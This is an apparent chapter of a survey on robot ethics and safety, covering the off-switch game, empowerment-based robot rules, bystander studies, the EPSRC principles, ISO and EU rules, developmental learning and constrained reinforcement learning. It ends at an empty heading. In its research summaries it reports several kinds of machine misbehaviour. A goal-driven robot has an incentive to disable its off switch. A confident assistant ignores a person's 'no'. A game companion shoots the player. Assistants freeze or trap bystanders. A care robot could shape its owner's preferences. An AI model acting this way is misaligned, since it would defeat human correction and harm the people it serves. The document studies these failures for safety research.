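The uncertainty matters most at the off switch. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, because it cannot reach the goal once somebody turns it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) analyses when uncertainty removes this reason. In the game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

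Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through Russell's example of an assistant that considers booking an expensive hotel. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to the traveller, with every value equally likely. If the assistant books without asking, the average value is 10. If it asks, the traveller approves whenever the value is positive. This happens 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking gains 8 points because the traveller rejects the bad bookings, which make up the other 40% of cases and would be worth −20 on average.

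Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, whatever the robot believes, waiting for the person's decision is never worse than acting or switching off, as long as the person vetoes all harmful actions and no others. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either harmful or beneficial. The robot doesn't need a special rule about obeying humans, because the person's veto gives it useful information about whether the action is harmful.

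### When asking stops being worthwhile

The advantage of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Neth's second example moves the range to between −10 and +90, so that the assistant is 90% sure the traveller wants the hotel. Booking outright is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, a difference that the person's mistakes can easily cancel.

| Range of possible values | Book at once | Ask first | Error rate above which asking is worse |
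|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 30.8% |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

The last column assumes that the traveller is equally likely to answer wrongly whether the booking is good or bad. If the error rate is e, asking is worth 18 − 26e in the first row and 40.5 − 41e in the second. Neth calculates the 1.2%, and the same method gives the figure for the first row. Errors can also occur when the assistant mishears "yes" as "no".

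For a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula for the benefit of waiting:

benefit = σ² × s − |μ| × c

The robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The person's judgement is represented by s, which measures how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty about the action's value therefore favours waiting for the person's decision. The robot has more reason to act without the person if it strongly expects the action to do good, and to switch itself off if it strongly expects harm. A robot car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should have a clear idea of its task and little trust in its passenger's judgement, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to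 offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular pattern of errors, and shows that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because it would accept correction but could no longer tell which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had many options.

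Neth also distinguishes asking from deferring. If the traveller answers wrongly 2% of the time, the confident assistant expects to do best by booking regardless of the answer, so it might still ask but would ignore a "no". His main objection is that everything depends on the robot's initial beliefs. Russell wanted to spare designers from having to specify what people want, but specifying the right beliefs about it may be just as hard.

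This objection means the principle offers no guarantee, which is a serious loss if the robot can do something irreversible. It weakens the principle less as ordinary guidance. In the first row of the table, the assistant would still do better to ask even if the traveller were wrong nearly a third of the time. The danger comes from confident robots. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that person to be irrational.

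### Keeping people's options open

Russell's chapter adds that a robot that knows nothing about someone's preferences will still take "empowering" actions, which give the person more to choose from. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, start from this idea of preserving options instead of arriving at it. They think that words like "harm" are too ambiguous for robots, and that even lawyers argue about what they cover. Their alternative is a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later perceives:

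E(r) = max I(A; S′ | r)

In this formula, r is the current situation, A is the agent's sequence of actions over the next few steps, and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. I is the mutual information between A and S′, meaning the number of bits of information that the actions provide about the outcome. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so E depends on what the agent could do rather than what it will do. Engineers use the same formula to calculate the capacity of a telephone line.

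If nothing happens by chance and the sensors can tell all the outcomes apart, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A person who can get to 8 places in the next few steps has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If a robot stops in the doorway and leaves them only 2 places to go, their empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A robot that tries to keep the person's empowerment high will move out of the way, even without a rule about doors. The person would also have little empowerment if their steps took them to random places, even with every door open.

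Three versions of this quantity take the place of Asimov's laws:

- **The person's empowerment** replaces the First Law. Serious injury, death and imprisonment all reduce what someone can do, so the robot tries to prevent them.
- **The person's influence on the robot** replaces the Second Law. It measures how much the person's actions can affect what the robot later perceives, and a robot that keeps this high stays responsive to them.
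- **The robot's own empowerment** replaces the Third Law, since a broken robot or one with an empty battery can't do much.

Protecting people's empowerment has a clear advantage over a law against harm. A robot that only minimised injuries might lock everyone up. In The Conversation, the Hertfordshire group points out that confinement would reduce people's empowerment, while opening a locked door would increase it.

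The replacement for the Second Law is less convincing. A robot that always did the opposite of what someone asked would be just as responsive, because the person's actions would determine its behaviour just as completely. Information theory doesn't distinguish between a signal and its inverse, so a robot built on this principle would still need another way to find out what an order meant. Salge and Polani don't expect to reproduce the laws exactly, and they say that their proposal isn't a complete account of ethical behaviour.

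### The companion that shot the player

Salge tested the idea on a computer-controlled companion in a video game. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), he describes how it stayed close to the human player without blocking their path and attacked enemies who threatened them. One level had a laser that could hurt the player but not the companion. As the player approached the beam, the companion had more and more to gain from blocking it, and eventually stood in the beam so the player could pass.

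At first the companion also kept away from the player as if afraid, which nobody had intended. The program looked only two or three steps ahead and assumed that the player would act at random, and so might shoot the companion at any moment. Salge's team changed the assumption so that the companion expected the player not to take away its empowerment.

The second problem was that the companion occasionally shot the player. A player with ten health points could lose eight or nine without losing any abilities, so over such a short period the injury didn't affect their empowerment. The team made lost health reduce the player's abilities, and made the companion value the player's empowerment somewhat more than its own. These changes worked, but the problem comes from defining harm as lost options, which excludes pain that leaves somebody's options intact. The second change also reintroduced a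 weight, which the proposal had seemed to avoid.

Salge had not implemented the method on a real robot at the time of the interview, because calculating empowerment far ahead in a realistic environment takes too much computation. The robot needs only a model of the short-term results of its actions, not a complete model of the world. For continuous movements, Salge and Polani describe a fast approximation that treats outcomes as a linear function of actions plus random noise. A short forecast might be enough to predict an imminent fall, but it would miss the months of restricted movement after a fracture. A robot that looks only a few seconds ahead may therefore barely distinguish a broken hip from a brief rest on the floor.

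### When one person's options cost another's

A robot that looks after only one person's empowerment doesn't take anyone else's into account. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects bystanders. They generated simulated 5-by-5 grids containing walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted a bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less influence over what happened next than with an assistant that acted at random. Each percentage below comes from 100 layouts.

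| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants pushed boxes towards the place the bystander wanted to reach and then stayed there for the rest of the episode. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because moving the box did not benefit the user. The assistants that could freeze people did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. The assistants' objective did not include the bystander, and none of them aimed to hurt the bystander.

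The last row shows how much the objective matters. Yang and colleagues suspect that a goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment by assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it already allows for such interference. That same assumption had made Salge's companion act as if it were afraid of the player. The percentages show how often bystanders lost influence, not how much, and a grid of 25 squares is much simpler than a hospital ward. But a care robot that stands in a corridor to keep it clear for its owner would restrict other people in much the same way.

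Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user did significantly worse. The sum weighted both people equally, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge no established answer to whose interests should come first.

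Russell faces the same difficulty. His chapter lists decisions that affect several people as an open problem. In his book *Human Compatible*, he rejects a robot that attends only to its owner's preferences, because the owner may not care about anyone else. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, criticises his refusal to allow loyal machines. The results for bystanders support Russell's view, at least for robots that move among strangers.

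### Weighing the fall

The expected harm to the owner, as before, is 3.0 for standing still (A), 0.9 for the catch (B) and 2.5 for putting the soup down first (C), but disobeying the order to keep away now adds a further harm, d. B and C both disobey it, so their totals are 0.9 + d and 2.5 + d, and C is always worse than B. A stays at 3.0, so the robot makes the catch unless d is more than 2.1. Since a scald has a weight of 2, the owner would have to mind the disobedience slightly more than a certain scald for the robot to stand still.

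These totals cover only the owner. A 50% chance of damage to the robot, with a weight of 2, raises B by 1.0, to 1.9. The catch is then the better option as long as d is below 1.1.

Small errors in the estimates matter much less here than they did under ranked rules. If only harm to the owner counts, B remains better than C even if every catch that avoids a fracture causes a scald (2.4 against 2.5). With the weight of a fracture kept at 10, B also does the owner less harm than C for any weight of a scald below 10. People who disagree about how bad a scald is can therefore still agree that B is better for the owner, provided they all think a fracture is worse.

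Under Russell's principles, the robot treats the order as evidence about what the owner wants. It has no time to ask the owner during the fall, but it could have asked the day before. Suppose it thinks that d lies somewhere between 0 and 4, with every value equally likely. If it never asks, it makes the catch, with an expected harm of 0.9 + 2 = 2.9, barely better than standing still. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it makes the catch when d is below 2.1 and otherwise stays put, which lowers the expected harm to about 2.45. Asking therefore prevents about 0.45 points of expected harm, equivalent to about a 4.5% chance of a fracture.

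Empowerment gives a less comfortable result, because the robot puts the soup down first if its own empowerment counts as much as the owner's. This example assumes that a fracture cuts the owner's reachable states from 8 to 2, a loss of 2 bits, and that damage to the robot also reduces its empowerment by 2 bits. A scald that leaves the owner able to move doesn't reduce the owner's empowerment. On average, the owner then loses 0.6 bits under A, 0.1 under B and 0.5 under C, while the robot loses 1.0 under B. The combined losses are 0.6, 1.1 and 0.5, so the robot chooses C. To make it catch the owner, a designer has to value the owner's empowerment more than 2.5 times as highly as the robot's.

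### Who decides what counts, and how much

The main objection to weighing is that whoever chooses the weights makes the moral judgement, and the calculation can't show whether that judgement is right. Somebody has to decide, for example, that a fracture is five times as bad as a scald. A designer who wanted a timid robot could set d at 3 to produce one, and use the calculation to justify it. Empowerment also needed a chosen ratio between the owner and the robot, and Yang and colleagues needed another between the user and the bystander.

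Supporters of weighing can reply that a robot can learn its weights and that people can inspect them. Learning the weights is practical because a robot rarely needs an exact number. An owner who says in advance that they would want the catch has shown that d is below 2.1, which is enough to decide what to do in this fall. The robot could then ask about a milder fall, in which standing still leads to a fracture only 15% of the time, so the expected harm of standing still is 1.5. If the owner still wants the catch, d must be below 0.6. A few such questions would settle what to do in most of the falls that a care robot is likely to meet.

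What people say also depends on their mood and on who is asking, and their preferences change over time. Russell warns that a machine rewarded for satisfying people's preferences might have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. For example, a care robot could discourage its owner from walking about alone until the owner preferred to sit, and then correctly report that preference.

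Inspection helps, but reading the weights isn't enough. The Andersons' driving principle fits into a few lines of plain English, yet its contradiction becomes apparent only when someone applies it to a case involving a pedestrian. An inspector would have to run many cases through the system, including ones its designers never considered, and check what it chooses.

Anderson and Anderson also think that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. In their test, the ethicists disagreed most about whether to press a patient who refuses treatment, which sets the patient's welfare against their right to decide. An order to keep away raises the same conflict. By this standard, a designer could reasonably fix the weights of fractures and scalds in advance, but the owner should decide how much weight the order gets, and the robot would have to ask before anyone falls.

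## Principles for the people who build robots

If whoever chooses a robot's weights makes the moral judgement, it makes sense to address the rules to that person. On this view, a robot is a product like a kettle or a car, and the people who design, sell and use it are responsible for its safety. The robot has no duties, so it doesn't need to understand what harm is, and people can apply the rules without waiting for better AI.

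### The five EPSRC principles

In September 2010, a group from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences met at a retreat organised by two British research councils. One of them, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, published the group's five principles online in 2011. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) later reprinted them in a journal. The group objected to Asimov's laws mainly because they address robots as if they were people, when any law has to apply to the humans who design and use robots.

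| Principle | What people have to do |
|---|---|
| Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, except for national security. | Designers must not build weapons for civilian life. |
| Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. Robots should comply with existing law, including on privacy. | Designers and operators have to balance a robot's usefulness against people's rights, for example when a care robot monitors a patient day and night. |
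| Robots are products, and the way people design them should assure safety and security. | Manufacturers have to test robots and protect them against hackers before selling them. |
| Robots are manufactured artefacts and should not deceive vulnerable users. | Makers have to give users a way to find out what the robot really is. |
| It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot. | Somebody has to be on record as responsible, as the registered keeper of a car is. |

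Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure people, whereas the EPSRC group forbids designers to build a robot for that purpose. The group replaces Asimov's requirement that robots obey orders with a requirement that people obey the law. The robot no longer has a duty to preserve itself, because protecting it is its owner's responsibility, like putting an alarm on a house. The group deleted a phrase that would have let manufacturers or owners build in "self defence", such as electric shocks against thieves.

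The ban on deception has no counterpart in Asimov's laws. Boden and colleagues worried that a company could sell someone a companion robot, wait until the buyer became attached to it, and then claim that the robot had needs that cost money. They spent a lot of time on the wording because they also thought it could be good for a robot to seem intelligent.

Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, objects that the principles leave "safety" underspecified, and that requiring products to be safe is redundant because consumer law already requires it. The second objection would be stronger if robot builders reliably followed existing law. Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov: The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, describe a Carnegie Mellon University team that set out in 1995 to drive a car autonomously from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without getting all the necessary permissions,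 until the authorities stopped them in Kansas. They complain that some research groups would rather ask for forgiveness than permission.

### Asimov's laws rewritten

Robin Murphy, the rescue-robot researcher, and David Woods, who studies how people work with machines, proposed a replacement for each of Asimov's laws:

1. A human may not deploy a robot unless the people and the robot, working together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
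2. A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect its own existence, as long as this allows a smooth transfer of control to others and is consistent with the other two laws.

Only the law on deployment has a human as its subject. It requires developers to prepare for failures, for instance by fitting recorders like an aircraft's black box and making the robot stop or return when it loses its signal. Murphy and Woods don't accept that a developer can excuse an accident by calling it unpredictable, because some disturbances are virtually certain to happen even if nobody can predict each one in detail.

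The law on roles mentions only the robot, but it requires designers to work out in advance who may ask the robot for what. Asimov's robots had to obey any human, whereas a robot built to follow this law might ignore a hacker and ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request.

The law on self-protection also applies to designers, who decide how much autonomy a robot gets. Murphy and Woods point out that since the 1960s engineers have been able to build robots that will not drive into an obstacle unless explicitly ordered to. Manufacturers often leave this ability out because the sensors cost money. A remote operator working with a time delay then has to prevent every collision, which Murphy and Woods compare to an astronaut asking mission control for permission to duck. Control may also have to pass from the person to the machine. For example, an aircraft's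 software may reject some of the pilot's commands when there is very little time to react.

According to *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016), these laws still assume, as Asimov's do, that a robot can make moral decisions. This seems true of the law on roles. If a patient tells a robot to leave and a nurse tells it to stay, the designer may already have decided that the nurse takes priority, but the robot still has to recognise the nurse and notice when the patient has a good reason to want it gone. Murphy and Woods acknowledge part of this problem when they call it ironic that their laws require more capable robots.

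### The case against moral machines

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, want to keep such decisions away from robots. By an artificial moral agent they mean a robot that reasons morally about a situation without a person's input at the time. They examine the reasons that researchers give for building such robots, reject all of them, and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

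Some researchers argue that artificial moral agents are inevitable because robots will work in hospitals and other places where lives are at stake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in such a place without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when the caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Corti may help save a life, but the operator decides what to do.

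Engineers made lawnmowers and lift doors safer with guards and sensors instead of moral reasoning, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject others' argument that robots should be moral agents because they can hurt people. People also restrict where they use dangerous things, such as by keeping chainsaws out of daycare centres, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins would do the same with robots too complex to predict. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know its next move, but this is harmless because the program can only play Go. They add that manufacturers who mean "safe" should say "safe", since a "moral" robot sounds like one that cares about its owner.

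Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that a robot should judge whether people are misusing it. To show how hard it is to program the right response, they describe a woman who has been drinking and tries to drive away from a violent partner, but a breathalyser in her car stops the engine from starting. However, the breathalyser is the sort of simple safety device they recommend elsewhere, and it traps her because it works the same way whatever her reason for driving.

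### Choices that designers did not foresee

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they think some other machines need more than safety. They give three examples. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it also won't pull out someone who has fallen in. A robot that hands out scarce medicine has to choose between patients, however safe it is. And a robot designed only for safety would insist that a patient take medicine the patient has a right to refuse. In each case, Formosa and Ryan would let the robot decide only if handing the decision to a human is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

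In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the programmer Ben Byford says that a robot with only built-in safety features may do nothing when it meets a situation its code doesn't cover. His co-author Fabio Fossa considers programming robots to freeze whenever a moral question comes up, but notes that they would then lose their autonomy and much of their appeal.

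The dispute therefore depends on how far people can restrict a robot's surroundings. Alejandro Rosas, another co-author, thinks that in a limited domain designers can write down what to do in each situation, so the robot needs no moral reasoning of its own. This is plausible for a machine that delivers linen along one corridor, but much less so for a household robot that people buy because it can handle requests nobody listed in advance. The orchestrator in such a robot already selects between ways of carrying out a request, and some of those choices will affect people's safety whether or not anyone calls them moral. A manufacturer could comply with the moratorium by removing the word "ethical" from its advertising without changing how the robot behaves.

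The EPSRC group considered robots that learn and concluded that one or more humans are always responsible when such a robot breaks the law. This establishes who must answer for the damage, but not how the robot should act at the time.

Alan Winfield belonged to that group and also built the robots that have a consequence engine. In Poulsen and colleagues, he agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that robots with explicit ethical reasoning are not inevitable. In 2019 they existed only as a few laboratory prototypes, and he was sceptical about using them in the real world. He regards his own work as a scientific test of whether a machine can model moral behaviour. His position is consistent, but it is little help to a manufacturer whose robot may have to rescue someone.

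Adam Poulsen suggests a compromise in which safety features always override the robot's ethical decisions. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer, because the user values independence, but takes back control when they are about to hit something. This works well when the danger comes from the robot's own movement, but the override could also stop a care robot from catching its owner during a fall.

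Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun (2009), in *Toward the Human–Robot Co-Existence Society*, proposed that the law deal directly with robots whose behaviour in unstructured surroundings nobody can fully predict. They called the danger from such robots "open-texture risk". To limit it, they proposed "safety intelligence", a set of restrictions on the robot's AI that serve only to keep it safe, within a legal framework. They doubted that Asimov's laws were a suitable basis for this. Safety intelligence requires less of a robot than moral agency does, and lawmakers, who answer to the public, would have a say in its limits. But a legislature cannot foresee every situation in a home any better than a designer can, so the restrictions would either be vague or leave gaps.

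### Risk assessment and the ISO standards

The EPSRC principles became part of BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots. But in practice, manufacturers rely mainly on risk assessment. They describe how people will use the robot, including foreseeable misuse, list what could go wrong, and estimate how likely and how severe each injury would be. They then reduce the risks by changing the design if possible, otherwise by adding guards and sensors, and only as a last resort by warning the user.

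For the falling owner, this means that the manufacturer decides before selling the robot whether it may carry hot liquid near a frail person. If requiring a sealed container removes the 20% risk of a scald, catching the owner carries a 5% risk of injury instead of 25%. Even a robot that follows Asimov's laws in strict order would then catch the owner.

ISO 10218 applies this method to industrial robots. One part is for companies that make the robots, and the other is for companies that install them in a workplace. The 2025 edition includes limits on how hard a robot may press or strike a person working beside it. ISO had previously published these limits separately. An engineer can check them by letting the robot's arm hit a force sensor.

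ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including those that fetch things, help people move or carry people. Manufacturers have to consider hazards such as collisions, falls and batteries, as well as wrong decisions by the robot. A wrong decision could include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, but manufacturers have to identify such cases themselves. The standard sets no test of whether a robot recognises that a particular food is dangerous to a particular person, so two manufacturers could both follow it and sell robots that differ greatly in semantic safety.

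ISO 25785-1, a standard for self-balancing robots, is still a draft. It mainly addresses physical safety and covers only industrial robots, so it will not apply to humanoids in private homes even after ISO adopts it.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Manufacturers can usually choose whether to follow an ISO standard, but they must obey product law. The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Some guides still give the original date of 14 January, but a table by IBF Solutions shows that a correction moved it by six days. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that machines placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the old directive, and that the new rules respond to risks from AI and autonomous mobile machines.

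The EU changed the Machinery Regulation again before it applied. Under an amending law in effect since 27 July 2026, the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery are to become part of that regulation instead of applying under the EU's AI Act. According to the Council of the EU, the high-risk rules apply to AI embedded in products from 2 August 2028, about a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply.

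EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the regulation as the main framework for AI systems that perform a safety function in a machine. A model that detects a person and stops the robot's arm clearly performs a safety function. It is less clear whether an orchestrator does so when it chooses a snack, although that choice could be more dangerous if someone in the house has a nut allergy. The manufacturer must still meet the general health and safety requirements for the whole machine, but this protects the person with the allergy only if the risk assessment covers the choice of snack.

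## Developmental learning: raising a robot to behave well

A risk assessment protects people only from dangers that somebody thought of in advance. Parents don't raise a child from a list of such dangers, yet they expect the child to cope later with situations nobody discussed. Supporters of developmental learning hope a robot can learn to do the same.

### The child machine

The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), who wanted a machine that could pass for a human in conversation. He estimated that writing the program by hand would take about sixty people fifty years. He thought it would be quicker to write a simple program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. If one child machine learned badly, the experimenter could try another. This resembles evolution but should be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that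 might fix it.

The machine would learn partly from rewards and punishments. Turing defined a punishment as a signal that makes the events just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward as one that makes them more likely, so neither requires the machine to feel anything. He also saw that this is a slow way to teach, because each reward or punishment conveys at most one bit of information. Picking out one rule among 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no signals, while a teacher who can use language needs one sentence. Turing therefore wanted an additional, "unemotional" channel for giving orders. In a robot, this channel would also prevent harm, since a punishment comes only after the robot has done something wrong.

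Turing taught one child machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. Learned behaviour would also never be completely certain, because otherwise the machine couldn't unlearn it. That uncertainty is a serious drawback in a robot that does hazardous tasks, such as carrying hot soup. A child machine may also contain no clause that explains a decision, unlike the Andersons' learned principle.

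### Learning norms through a body

The roboticist Alexandre Pitti (2018), in *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI on the Questions of Ethics*, applied Turing's proposal to ethics. He wants robots to learn ethical rules from people, by imitation and trial and error, instead of having engineers code any. He argues that people and robots change each other as they interact, so every situation is potentially new. A robot also knows the world only through its senses, so it has to learn what a word like "hot" means from what it perceives when it handles hot things. A separate ethics module would be cut off from the processes the robot uses to perceive and move.

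The argument from novelty is weaker than it looks, because if every situation is new, the robot's past experience won't fit exactly either, and a learner has to generalise just as someone applying a rule does. The objection to a separate module is stronger. Winfield's e-puck had such a module, and it had information about the hole only because the researchers had programmed the map. But the module kept other robots out of the hole, so this approach can work where designers define "danger" themselves.

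Pitti reports no experiment, and some of his remarks about technology are out of date. He wrote that no robot could even roughly recognise a scene or grasp an object satisfactorily, but in July 2026 Google DeepMind showed a humanoid that found a watering can and put it in the right bin. The foundation models behind such robots learn a good deal about hot water from text and images, without touching it. This doesn't refute his view that a body helps, but it counts against the claim that a body is necessary.

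### From predicting movements to understanding people

The learning that Pitti describes begins with the robot's own body. The robot predicts what its sensors will register after a movement, compares this with what actually happens, and corrects the prediction by part of the error. In its simplest form:

new prediction = old prediction + a × (observation − old prediction)

Suppose the robot expects a push to move a cup 10 centimetres, and the cup always moves 6. With a = 0.5, its successive predictions are 10, 8, 7 and 6.5. Once its predictions are good, the robot can begin to use its errors to distinguish itself from others. If the cup moves when the robot expected it to stay still, somebody or something else has probably moved it.

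The robot's next step is to map other people's bodies onto its own. The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff proposed that infants understand what others do by treating them as "like me". A robot built on this idea would match a person's reaching arm to its own arm and use its own predictions to work out what the person is reaching for. It could then imitate the action, and the person could correct it. Pitti connects this to mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches someone else do the same thing. He calls robot designs based on mirror neurons speculative.

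The mapping between the robot's body and a person's works only as far as the two are alike. A metal gripper can hold a bowl at 80°C without damage, so a robot could handle hot soup for years without learning that it burns skin. Someone has to tell the robot this or build in an equivalent of pain.

Minoru Asada (2014), in *Towards Artificial Empathy*, wants a robot's empathy to develop along the same path as natural empathy, because earlier attempts covered only specific situations. His model in *Development of artificial empathy* (2015) includes emotional contagion, affective empathy and cognitive empathy. Emotional contagion is the spread of one individual's state to another, as when one crying baby sets off the next. Affective empathy means sharing a feeling while knowing that it belongs to someone else, which requires distinguishing self from other. Cognitive empathy adds an understanding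 of the other's point of view. *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind* likewise has the robot experience artificial pain before it shares anyone else's.

These stages matter for a care robot because contagion alone may not make it helpful. A robot that only caught its owner's distress could relieve its own by leaving the room. To help, it has to recognise that the problem is the owner's and then work out what the owner needs.

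### Learning norms from what people do

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz have proposed that robots learn norms from both examples and instruction. Each can fill gaps in the other. A robot might learn how close to stand by watching people, but someone should tell it about a person's nut allergy so that it doesn't have to learn from an allergic reaction.

In *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues tested how much a program can learn from examples alone. Meltzoff, one of the team, notes in I-LABS's *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn* that, besides drilling children in specific tasks, parents act in the general way they want their children to act. In the experiment, 300 people in the United States played a video game in which two cooks make onion soup in adjoining kitchens. One cook has a much longer walk to the onions.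 The other can pass onions across, but this takes time and so loses points.

Oliveira and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, instead of looking for behaviour that earns a given reward as ordinary reinforcement learning does. If players keep giving up points to pass onions, the program infers that they value sharing. The researchers measured how much players valued sharing by dividing the average learned reward along a path that ends in sharing an onion by the average along a path that ends in cooking it.

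In the first round, the 110 participants who identified as Latino shared 0.24 onions per soup, and the 190 who identified as White shared 0.14. The agents trained on each group's play picked up this difference. According to the University of Washington (2025), the difference carried over to a new situation, in which the agents decided whether to give some of their money to someone in need. Agents that had only learned to copy movements in a kitchen could not have applied what they learned to this new decision.

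However, players varied much more within each group than between the groups. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, while the averages differed by only 0.10. An agent that learns a group's average will therefore misjudge many of its members, so a household robot would do better to learn from the people it lives with. The stakes were also very low, since a generous player lost only points. The University of Washington calls for tests with competing values and more complicated problems.

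Oliveira and colleagues also trained one agent on data in which nobody ever shared, and as they expected, it scored at the bottom of the scale. The method recovers whatever the teachers value, good or bad. Human players also learned from example. Those whose computer-controlled partner had helped them in the second round shared significantly more in the third, while sharing stayed about the same among those it hadn't helped. This supports Pitti's view that people and machines shape each other's conduct, so a selfish robot could make its owners less generous.

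### Maximising reward under a limit on harm

Most robots that learn today are trained differently from the way Pitti recommends. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), developers train most VLAs first on images and text from the internet, then to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. One collection contains about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. Li and colleagues warn that some demonstrations come from unvetted sources. A robot that only copies successful deliveries of a cup also gets little practice at noticing when the cup is about to tip over.

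Trial and error can supply this practice, but a robot rewarded only for finishing a task gets no penalty for breaking things on the way. Constrained learning also counts safety violations. The robot looks for the behaviour with the highest expected reward among those whose expected number of violations stays below a limit.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this to a simulated mobile robot with an arm. They used 150,000 indoor scenes and counted five kinds of violation:

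- getting stuck or colliding in a narrow corner
- hitting something the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see
- damaging fragile things near the object it was handling
- knocking down something unstable, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

Each violation counted as 1 point. The limit was 20% of the points the robot accumulated when it trained on task reward alone. For finding an object, it accumulated 11.6 points per trip, so the limit was about 2.3.

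To enforce the limit, the training program scores behaviour as reward − λ × cost, where λ works like a price on violations. After each round, it adjusts the price:

new λ = old λ + 0.035 × (average cost − limit)

If the robot averages 12.3 points against a limit of 2.3, λ rises by 0.35. If it later averages 1.3, λ falls by 0.035. The penalty for violations keeps rising until the robot stays within the limit, so designers don't have to guess the right penalty beforehand. The table gives each method's success rate, followed by its average points per trip.

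| Task | Reward only | Fixed penalty | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%; 12.4 | 75.0%; 4.8 | 86.5%; 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%; 7.1 | 91.8%; 7.5 | 92.8%; 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5%; 43.4 | 45.0%; 18.2 | 63.7%; 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the limit cut the three tasks' combined costs by 83.58% compared with reward-only training. Elsewhere they give the cost of fetching as 8.984 instead of 8.084, which would make the reduction about 82%. Either way, the robot became much more careful without getting worse at its tasks. On tasks it could not complete, it averaged 2.2 points, against 71.7 for the reward-only version, and it often stopped moving after a while instead of bumping into things.

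The robot mostly learned to avoid bumping into things. Corners and unseen obstacles made up 96% of the reward-only robot's violations, and these fell sharply under the limit. Contact with dangerous equipment was slightly more frequent under the limit than with reward alone (0.065 against 0.020 per trip), although the original model had been worse than both. A difference this small may be due to chance, but the total could hide a real increase, because touching a hot stove counts the same as hitting a door. Zhang and colleagues suggest weighting violations by severity in future. None of the five types of violation involves injury to a person, so the results are evidence of careful handling of furniture and objects, and only indirect evidence of safety around people.

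### Average cost and the single accident

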